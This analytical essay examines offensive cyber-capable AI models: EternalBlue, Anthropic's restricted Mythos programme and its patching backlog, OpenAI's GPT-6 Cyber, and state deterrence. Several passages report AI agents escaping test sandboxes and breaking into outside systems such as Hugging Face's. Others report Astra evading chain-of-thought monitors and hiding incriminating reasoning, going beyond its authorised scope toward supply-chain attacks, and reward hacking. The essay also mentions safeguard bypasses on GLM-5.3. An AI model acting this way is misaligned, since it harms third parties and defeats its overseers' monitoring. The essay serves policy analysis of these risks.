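If an exploit is stolen, a government can warn the software's maker, a remedy it lacks for a stolen bomb. In this case the warning seems to have worked as well as a late warning could, since the patch came out a month before EternalBlue became public. But the remedy depends on the agency noticing the theft and on millions of users installing the patch before attackers reach them.

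Many of those strangers, such as patients in England and banks in Ukraine, were outside the United States and had no way to vote out a government that guarded its tools badly, as Americans in principle could. In the asteroid example, country C could at least object before the launch. Nobody could have asked the hospitals or banks about EternalBlue without revealing the secret, so only officials could speak for them. Some officials, at Commerce or Homeland Security for instance, have good reasons to argue for disclosure, but none is accountable to the foreign hospitals and banks that a leaked tool can affect.

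## Claude Mythos and restricted access for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, but not to the public, through Project Glasswing. It wanted the defenders to repair the flaws the model found before anyone else had a model as good. The NSA, by contrast, had kept EternalBlue secret so it could continue using it.

### A decision about access

Anthropic says the model's hacking skill was a by-product of its general coding ability. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* adds that the company did not train the model on security tasks. Anthropic therefore had to decide whether to withhold the model, give it to some defenders or sell it to everyone. Giving defenders access to a skill that arose this way is easier to justify than building a dangerous capability on purpose.

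This explanation is less convincing for the models that followed. Anthropic may want Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 mainly for work other than hacking, but it released them knowing that such models are good at it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* presents the Mythos line as the company's best for cybersecurity and biology research, and reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on one cybersecurity test, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1.

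### What the model found

Anthropic described a few of the first discoveries in April. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run firewalls and other critical equipment. An attacker could crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to process video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Developers had patched all of these flaws by the time Anthropic announced them.

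Anthropic reported that by 22 May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model.

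Mozilla's experience is some of the best evidence that a less dangerous model would not have done as well. If Mozilla had used only Opus 4.6, it would probably have missed most of the 271 flaws. But Mozilla may have searched harder with Mythos than with Opus 4.6, and the total does not show how many of the flaws an attacker could have used.

### The patching bottleneck

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the repair. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws have reached that stage, because companies often repair their own software without announcing it. More is public about open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic scans this software itself and reports flaws to the people who maintain each project.

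Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures for reports and patches to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) has since updated the figures.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models had found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

A candidate is a suspected flaw. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainers. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about one in six of the total, and confirmed 94% of them as real. Anthropic says this human review limits the pace of the work, and that it has confirmed many flaws it has not yet had the capacity to report.

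To get around the delay, Anthropic sends some reports to maintainers without outside review, often at the maintainers' request. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had been sent this way. The maintainers must then check the reports themselves, and many are volunteers who already receive large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports. In May, some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw.

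Checking the findings can take hours and reveal little. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Glasswing* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, received five "confirmed" findings from Mythos. After hours of review, only one proved to be a vulnerability, and its severity was low. Cornelißen also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

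Between the two dates in the table, maintainers patched 532 more flaws, or about three a day. At that rate, patching the other 4,458 Anthropic has reported would take nearly four years. The real backlog is probably smaller, since some reports are wrong or describe flaws that are not worth fixing, and Anthropic may not notice every patch.

Companies patch their own code much faster than open-source maintainers do. Anthropic said in May that customers had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. The companies' flaws may have been easier, but the companies also had staff who could change the code without waiting for a volunteer. For much open-source software, more maintainers might therefore prevent more harm than a better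 model. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations in April and offered another $35 million in August, but the second sum is in Claude usage credits, which do not pay for maintainers' time.

VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, is harsher about the results in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counting only 217 fixes. According to Cornelißen, that count comes from the 217 entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch.

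VulnCheck also treated about 1,650 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic itself had listed twice. An earlier VulnCheck post has better evidence of rediscovery. It describes an OpenSSL flaw that a group called AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

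VulnCheck's other main criticism is that the danger was exaggerated, since attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. This low number is hard to interpret. The flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or developers may have fixed them before attackers could use them, which was the purpose of the project.

### From 50 organisations to three tiers

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

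A week later Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the public version, Claude Fable 5, passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The other version, Claude Mythos 5, had some of these safeguards lifted and went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. A US government order then temporarily suspended access to both.

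Since then, only safeguards have stood between the public and a Mythos-level model. Anthropic concluded from its own tests that breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". If someone found and shared a reliable way to break them, the effect would be much like releasing Mythos 5 to everyone, at least until Anthropic blocked the method.

In August, Anthropic began offering Mythos 5 through security products that return only a finished result, such as a suggested patch. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because the customer cannot ask the model to write an exploit. But the company's own scanning product also gives customers a list of the flaws it finds. A dishonest customer could use that list to decide where to attack, so the safety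 of the arrangement depends partly on customers scanning only code they own.

The three tiers followed in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious programs, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
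| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

All three tiers include the Mythos models, but their safeguards differ. Anthropic normally keeps customers' data to check for misuse. It reviews applications for the Specialized tier with the US government. Some activities are prohibited in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

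In November Anthropic added Mythos 5.2, which costs about a third as much to use as Mythos Preview did. A lower price lets defenders scan more code, but it does not help them repair what they find. Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts still considered repair the bottleneck.

### How much a head start helps

Project Glasswing rests mainly on the premise that defenders who get the model first can repair flaws before attackers have a similar model. How much this helps depends on how long the repairs take.

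Suppose defenders get the model *L* days before attackers get an equally good one, and need *T* days to find a flaw, patch it and get the patch installed. Assume attackers find the flaw as soon as they have their own model. If both sides started on the same day, users would be exposed for *T* days. With the head start, they are exposed for *T* − *L* days, or not at all if *T* is less than *L*.

The table shows three invented cases, each with a lead of 130 days. The first three columns of numbers are in days from when defenders get the model.

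| Software | Flaw found | Patch released | Patch installed | Days exposed with head start | Days exposed without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online service run by its maker | 10 | 24 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Browser that updates itself | 30 | 44 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Open-source code inside hospital equipment | 40 | 100 | 300 | 170 | 300 |

The head start completely protects the online service and the browser. It spares the hospital more days of exposure than either, but still leaves it exposed for almost six months. The hospital's result may be too optimistic, because attackers can compare the old code with the patched code and may be able to work out the flaw, even with a weaker model. The hospital could then be in danger from day 100, when the patch comes out, rather than day 130. For equipment like the hospital's, a faster way to install patches would help more than a slightly longer lead.

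The lead was shorter than Anthropic expected. In June it predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI already had one that came close. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both companies' models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists two April jumps in hacking ability, from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, among the largest AISI had ever seen.

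Developers run those models on their own computers, where they can block users and watch for misuse. An open-weight model is more useful to attackers because anyone can download it, remove its safeguards and run it unobserved. AISI found that the best open-weight models of early summer were 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

On 14 August, about 130 days after Project Glasswing began, the Chinese company Zhipu announced GLM-5.3. Zhipu said the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Like Anthropic, Zhipu first limited access to trusted partners, but it soon released the weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis Anthropic published in late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues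 (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and concluded that the models Anthropic had warned about "have now arrived".

GLM-5.3 may not quite match Mythos Preview. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, rates it equal to the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that means models from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Even so, defenders had at most a few months more than the 130 days in the example. That was enough time for Mozilla to repair hundreds of flaws, but not for open-source maintainers to deal with most of theirs.

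### Whether the feared attacks came

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview's weights in April. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and there was little sign of the predicted disaster.

A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), published at the end of that month, Lambert largely stood by this argument but admitted to being nervous about it. The essay also gives an example of why a flaw does not lead directly to harm. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, but a real attacker would still have had to get people to visit.

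The autumn is not a fair test of what would have happened in April, because the partners had been repairing software with Mythos for months by the time anyone could download GLM-5.3. If attackers achieved little, those repairs may be part of the reason. The October disclosures are just as hard to interpret, since a surge in known flaws could come from defenders working faster as well as from attackers.

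### The case for wider access

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, argues that restricting these models helps attackers. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy ... makes us way less safe* (2026), he says that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. In his view, skilled attackers gain less from a better tool because they can already break into almost any organisation. They can also use open-weight models, and are unlikely to rely on a closed model whose developer may catch them. Saxe therefore wants companies to offer their best cybersecurity models widely, monitor for abuse, and respond to it quickly.

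The point about skilled attackers leaves out the unskilled ones. As Zhuo and colleagues argued, cheap AI agents could make it profitable to attack small organisations that no expert would bother with. Monitoring is also limited, because a request to find flaws in a popular program looks much the same from a defender as from a criminal, who may have used the answer before anyone reviews the conversation.

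Saxe also observes that most break-ins depend on basic failings, such as outdated software or accounts protected only by a password. This is a good reason to help ordinary defenders, but it weakens the claim that they need Mythos, since they could fix many of these failings without it.

Restriction can also distort competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Anthropic's launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products and got the model before many of their competitors.

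Anthropic replies that it chose organisations whose software many others depend on. When Microsoft or the Linux developers repair a flaw, a small clinic benefits without access to the model. But these repairs do not protect software that the clinic wrote or commissioned. Anthropic accepts that a few hundred partners are not enough, and said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools.

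Anthropic moved closer to Saxe's position with the October tiers. An individual researcher can apply for Defense access and should normally hear back within two days. Permission to write exploits is still harder to get, especially for newcomers. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates.

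### The danger of limited access

Every additional partner gives attackers another way to reach the model. If each partner had a 1% chance per year (an invented figure) of letting an outsider into its account, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. Anthropic therefore cannot rely on every account staying secure and has to limit what an intruder could do.

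Partners use Claude Mythos over the internet and never hold its weights, so Anthropic can close a stolen account, whereas nobody could recall the NSA's EternalBlue. Anthropic also requires customers to take precautions, which for the two higher tiers include background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

But an intruder could keep any exploits the model had already written, or copy a partner's list of unrepaired flaws. In May, Anthropic itself had a list of 827 confirmed flaws, rated high or critical, that it had not yet reported to maintainers. Unlike the NSA with EternalBlue, Anthropic intended to have the flaws repaired, but a thief could use them in the same way. The patching bottleneck therefore both delays protection and increases the danger of theft.

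*Anthropic limits access to Mythos, its new cybersecurity AI model* (2026) reports that details of the project leaked online days before the launch. A leak of the model's weights would have been far worse, because Anthropic could not have withdrawn them.

The model itself could also cause harm, even if no one stole it and every customer was honest. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers disclosed cases in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked into outside systems. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 was less prone to such escapes in controlled tests. Vetting customers does little to prevent escapes, because an agent can escape while working for someone who means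 no harm.

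## GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained to find and exploit flaws

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026. The company started with GPT-6 Astra, its general model from September, and trained it further to find vulnerabilities and confirm that an attacker could exploit them. Anthropic, by contrast, described the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview as a by-product of general ability. Among AI systems, GPT-6 Cyber is the closest case to building an offensive capability for defence.

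Shao reports that OpenAI also trains its Cyber models to refuse fewer requests that could come from either an attacker or a defender. It trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only targets that a researcher has authorised.

### Finding a flaw and proving it

A scanning tool might warn that a program copies file names into a space too small for long ones. The flaw is harmless if another part of the program always shortens the names first. Otherwise, an attacker might be able to crash the program or take over the machine. A successful attack on a test machine proves that the flaw is exploitable, which reading the code does not always reveal.

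OpenAI's work on Linux shows how this helps a team decide what to repair first. According to company figures reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities, meaning it triggered the faults on demand, and developed working exploits for 948 of them. Shao says developers had not previously known about 588 of these. The exploits could give someone with an ordinary account complete control of the machine, so an attacker would already need access to it.

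A team facing all 1,724 flaws could start with the 948 and rerun each exploit after the flaw is fixed to check the repair. In Firefox, the model showed that 30 known flaws were more severe than reported, and Mozilla might otherwise have put off fixing some of them.

A failed attempt to exploit a flaw proves much less than a successful one. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading general model in July, produced only 166 Linux exploits with the same research setup. If it was working on similar flaws, a team that trusted its failures would have put hundreds of exploitable flaws at the bottom of the list. Defenders who sort flaws this way therefore need a model about as good as the attackers' models. This is a strong argument for giving them a powerful one.

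But the second step is also the more dangerous one. A description of a flaw is of limited use to someone who doesn't know how to exploit it, and even the professional developers in RAND's study typically took 22 days to write an exploit. A finished exploit removes that obstacle. The skill also works on publicly known flaws, so an attacker could use it against unpatched computers, as WannaCry did. On OpenAI's ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a specified flaw, GPT-6 Cyber succeeded 48.5% of the time, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

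Defenders sometimes don't need to build an exploit. The model also found 81 new Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, and OpenAI supplied evidence of each flaw and a test to reproduce it. Such a test only has to trigger the flaw, not take over the computer. Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after it received the reports.

### The Critical rating and who gets access

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach this level:

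- It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that neither the model nor Astra got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges, so the rating does not mean that GPT-6 Cyber can break into every system.

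OpenAI began preparing for a Critical model in August, when it could no longer rule out that Astra would qualify. It moved testing into isolated environments with restricted network access, better protected the model's weights, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also set up automatic monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent, including during training. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and can trigger a security response that can interrupt the model.

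OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes evaded this monitoring when testers told it to do so while carrying out sabotage. Astra can also control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI found such behaviour mainly in tests that asked for it, and otherwise found Astra less likely than Sol to break security rules. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra, so it probably shares both this improvement and the ability to sometimes evade monitors.

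OpenAI offers its security models through a programme called Daybreak, which has two levels. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins. Daybreak Red also covers authorised attacks. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Cyber only to selected Red customers and planned to give the rest access over the following weeks. It also created a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure.

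At launch, an organisation had to belong to Daybreak Red and get further approval to use this model. OpenAI requires members to use single sign-on and a second proof of identity besides a password. By default, it also accepts requests to the model only from networks it has approved, so a thief with an employee's password could not log in from another network. These measures help against stolen accounts, but less against a dishonest employee of an approved customer.

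### Accidents and the honeypot test

OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026, models it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company, while working on a task OpenAI had given them. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to be more careful about what its user intends. OpenAI also tried to make the model less prone to reward hacking, or getting a good score in a way the designers did not want.

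To measure the result, OpenAI built a test called ExploitGym Honeypot. It gives the model a difficult assignment in an environment with other services that are deliberately easy to break into. Attacking any of those services counts as going out of bounds. According to Riley, GPT-5.6-Cyber did this in 5.51% of graded runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. Those runs left out the safety instructions that OpenAI adds when customers use the model. With those instructions, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds in every run.

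The almost eightyfold improvement is too large to dismiss. In 10,000 similar runs, the older model would go out of bounds about 550 times and the new one about seven times. But customers may run such a model far more than 10,000 times, and one intrusion into a hospital's systems could matter more than thousands of uneventful runs.

The perfect score with safety instructions is weaker evidence than it looks. A rate of 0.07% is about one run in 1,400. If OpenAI did 1,400 runs with the instructions, and the instructions made no difference, the chance of seeing no violations would still be more than one in three.

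The test also covers only one kind of mistake, which is crossing a clearly stated boundary. A real company's boundary may be unclear, because it may share servers with its suppliers and have no complete list of what it owns. The test also does not cover users who lie about the boundary. If a criminal with a stolen account tells the model that a bank has authorised an attack, a model that always stays within the stated scope will attack the bank.

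OpenAI also reported incidents in which its models accessed the public internet during evaluations that other organisations ran with reduced safeguards. In one, Britain's AISI had allowed internet access to make the exercise more realistic. In another, the security lab Irregular had meant to keep the model isolated.

Accidents like these can happen before any customer has the model, because testers have to turn off its usual safeguards to learn how dangerous it is. The expected harm *M* therefore includes the risks of both testing and releasing the model, and a company that builds it but never releases it still takes the testing risk.

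### Whether defenders needed a special model

Most of the striking figures for GPT-6 Cyber compare it with models from the previous generation, so they reflect both its special training and the better general model it started from. The better general model makes a large difference by itself. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra, without the special training, solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

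GPT-6 Cyber's advantage over Astra itself is less impressive. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber does better on most cybersecurity tasks. Irregular, which tested both, found them broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber was stronger on long tasks with many steps.

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results showing how much the general models could do in Zero Energy, an exercise in which models had to break into a simulated company network. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier exercise of this kind, but that network was small and weakly defended. Zero Energy's network had stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

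The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building it with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and that AISI expected it to withstand attacks for some time. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer general model, broke in on all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

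Luck is unlikely to explain 12 successes in a row, since a model that succeeded only half the time would manage that about once in 4,000 tries. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed the intruder and shut it out. AISI had also disabled the models' cybersecurity safeguards, so the public could not expect the same help from Astra.

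The low cost is harder to dismiss, because the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. If each attempt cost $50 and real defenders stopped 99 out of 100, an attacker would spend $5,000 per success and would profit from robbing any company of more than that. Zhuo and colleagues made this economic argument in February, when the agent was much less capable. The NCSC says in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI changes the risk for all organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the agency wants them to reassess their resilience now.

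Zero Energy therefore strengthens the case that defenders need a model this skilled, but makes it less clear that the model has to be GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI could instead have given approved customers Astra with fewer restrictions. Google similarly offers vetted defenders its own general model, Gemini 4 Argon, without the usual cybersecurity restrictions.

Defenders' problem with the general models was mostly refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work in tests, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2% for the version for Daybreak Blue customers. A professional who needed an exploit could get almost no help from Sol, even if it was capable of writing one. OpenAI had good reason to restrict a model that anyone could use, but those restrictions created part of the need for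 a special model.

The special training reduced refusals and made the model more capable. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits.

The best argument for the special model may be that it is less likely to attack the wrong target. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives some reason to want this, since it describes independent tests in which Astra went beyond its permitted scope. A supply chain attack tampers with software that other people will later install, so such a mistake could spread widely. But OpenAI's headline comparison on the honeypot test is with GPT-5.6-Cyber, and the company says Astra also stays within its authorised scope better than Sol did. The special training may therefore account for only part of the improvement.

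If the two models are nearly equal, building GPT-6 Cyber adds little benefit but also little danger, because someone who stole Astra's weights and removed its refusals would have most of the same capability. The more important decision was to build Astra, which OpenAI sells for every kind of work and would presumably have built even if no defender had asked for it. Anyone who thinks this level of hacking skill is too dangerous to create has to object to Astra.

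### Tools that only find and repair flaws

A safer substitute would have to find flaws without producing exploits. OpenAI has tested one such tool, Aardvark. Particle News describes it as an agent that scans all of a program's code and proposes patches, and reports that it had already found critical vulnerabilities. Google has promoted a small, inexpensive model for repeatedly scanning large amounts of code. A company can afford to run such a model every time a programmer changes something, and catch many flaws before the software reaches customers.

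A thief who stole the list of flaws from a tool that only finds them would still have to write the exploits, and the owner could delete the list once the flaws were repaired. Knowing exactly which flaws an attacker could use adds little for a company that can quickly repair everything on the list, but it matters much more to a team with more warnings than it can handle.

Code scanners also miss weaknesses that are not in the code. An intruder might get in with a reused password, find a server that trusts too many other machines, and reach the company's secrets through it, even if every program works as intended. In Zero Energy, the models found unintended ways into the network, even though its designers knew it better than anyone. To find such routes before criminals do, a company needs someone or something to try breaking in.

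### Machine-checked proofs

Programmers can sometimes prove that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. They state a property precisely, such as "this program never writes outside the memory it has reserved", and write a mathematical proof of it. A small, separate program then checks every step. The proof covers every input within its limits, while testing covers only the inputs someone tried, which is how automated tests missed the old flaw in FFmpeg.

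Formal verification used to be far too slow for most software. Verifying the core of seL4, a small operating system, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse). In some libraries, Claude first had to fix flaws that made the property false.

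Unlike a scanner or an exploit, a proof can show that a flaw cannot exist, so nobody has to work out how serious it would be. The owner can publish the proof without helping attackers, and users don't have to trust the model that wrote it, because the checker would reject a faulty step.

But a proof establishes only the property someone wrote down. A program might never misuse memory and still send a customer's records to the wrong person. Some of the October proofs are also narrow. One covers only test programs that perform a single sequence of steps, with inputs up to a fixed size. And the proofs don't protect a hospital that still runs the old version of a library, or one whose employee gives away a password.

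Proofs may not remove the need for a powerful model either. Writing them takes skill in coding and reasoning, and Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to the same skills. A developer can pursue proofs instead of training a model to exploit flaws and giving people access to that ability, but may still end up with a model that is good at hacking.

That leaves two jobs for which defenders have good reason to want exploits: ranking flaws when they cannot repair them all, and testing whether an intruder could get through a whole network. A company might need the network test only a few times a year. A specialist firm could run it for many companies with one closely watched account, so most organisations that could benefit from the capability would not need access to it.

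## Offensive AI as a deterrent between states

Governments may want AI that can break into computers both to test their own networks and to threaten other countries with retaliation. A rival that fears this may decide not to attack, in which case the government never has to carry out the threat.

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making it a bad bargain. An attack pays if

*s* × *G* > *c* + *a* × *F*,

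where *s* is the chance that it succeeds, *G* is the attacker's gain, *c* is the cost of trying, *a* is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and retaliates, and *F* is the harm the retaliation does. Deterrence by denial lowers *s*, for example through better security. Deterrence by punishment raises *a* × *F*.

Suppose an attack costs 1, would gain 100 and has an even chance of success, so its expected net gain is 49. If the victim has a one in five chance of identifying the attacker and retaliating, the retaliation must cost the attacker more than 245 to deter the attack. Without the threat of retaliation, the victim would have to reduce the chance of success to less than 1%. Combining better security with the threat of retaliation is easier. If security cuts the chance of success to 10%, the retaliation only has to cost the attacker a little over 45.

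Denial works against criminals and unknown attackers as well as governments. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that strategists often consider denial more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate a conflict.

### What a threat of punishment needs

Punishment deters only if the rival knows about the capability, believes the government would use it, and expects the government to work out who attacked.

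If a government shows a rival the software flaw it would use to black out a city, the rival can repair the flaw, whereas displaying a missile doesn't make it less effective. A good hacking model partly solves this problem, because its owner could reveal one exploit as proof and then find others. Published tests also show what a model can do without revealing any particular flaw. Anyone who has read about Zero Energy, for example, knows roughly what GPT-6.2 Astra can do to a network. But a rival with a similar model can search its own software for the flaws that the threat depends on.

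An exploit may not be enough either, because attackers usually need to have broken into a network beforehand to cause a blackout at short notice. In February 2024, US agencies warned that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into American power, water and transport networks, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. A Chinese planner might call this access a deterrent, but to the US it looks like preparation for an attack.

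The rival must also believe the threat. A government might hesitate to retaliate with a cyberattack because the damage could spread to other countries, as it did with NotPetya. But it can respond to the worst attacks in other ways, including sanctions and conventional weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. Offensive AI therefore adds little to deterrence of the worst attacks. It could matter more for smaller ones, where nobody would believe a nuclear threat.

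Identifying the attacker takes time. The US government publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry about seven months after the attack, and Russia for NotPetya after nearly eight. AI may make attackers harder to identify. If hackers in many countries use the same open-weight model, the model's typical behavior will not reveal who was running it. A victim also has to consider that nobody may have ordered the attack, because models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

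Much state hacking is spying, which governments seldom punish severely because they do it themselves. In autumn 2025, for example, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely by itself. Few spies would believe a threat to retaliate for such a campaign by causing a blackout. The victim may not even know that an intrusion was espionage, since reading files and sabotaging a network often require the same access.

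### The case for building it anyway

Supporters of offensive AI argue that rivals will have it regardless. Attackers already use AI. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack*, reported that researchers had found it identifying flaws, generating commands and carrying out parts of break-ins. In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the US defence contractor Booz Allen describes how it set 18 American and Chinese models to attack a realistic business network. It judged them by the network's records rather than by what the models reported. In the original round of tests, all but one got in, and four took full control.

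A state without offensive tools also cannot disrupt its attackers by breaking into their systems. Disruption differs from deterrence because it can work on an attacker who does not fear retaliation. Supporters add that skill in attack improves defence. It does help with proving flaws and testing networks, but a government can do both on its own systems without preparing to attack anyone else's.

The US government has accepted much of this case. President Trump's cyber strategy, released on 6 March 2026, has six pillars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the first pillar, on shaping adversaries' behaviour, puts more emphasis on offensive operations. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026) reports that the strategy also promises companies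 new incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks.

In August the White House authorised cybersecurity firms to strike foreign targets, as Tucker (2026) reported in *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns*. In September the Justice Department was still working out rules for companies that hack criminal groups, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *New FBI cyber strategy seeks faster action against hackers, larger industry role*. Private strikes could weaken deterrence between states because a country hacked by a company must decide whether the company's government ordered the attack, and may retaliate against that government even if it had not.

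The US military is also seeking more money for AI. US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations in computer networks, requested $5 million for "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal year 2026 and $138 million in 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*). Officials have previewed a new military strategy that emphasises offensive operations and AI, according to DiMolfetta (2026, *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*).

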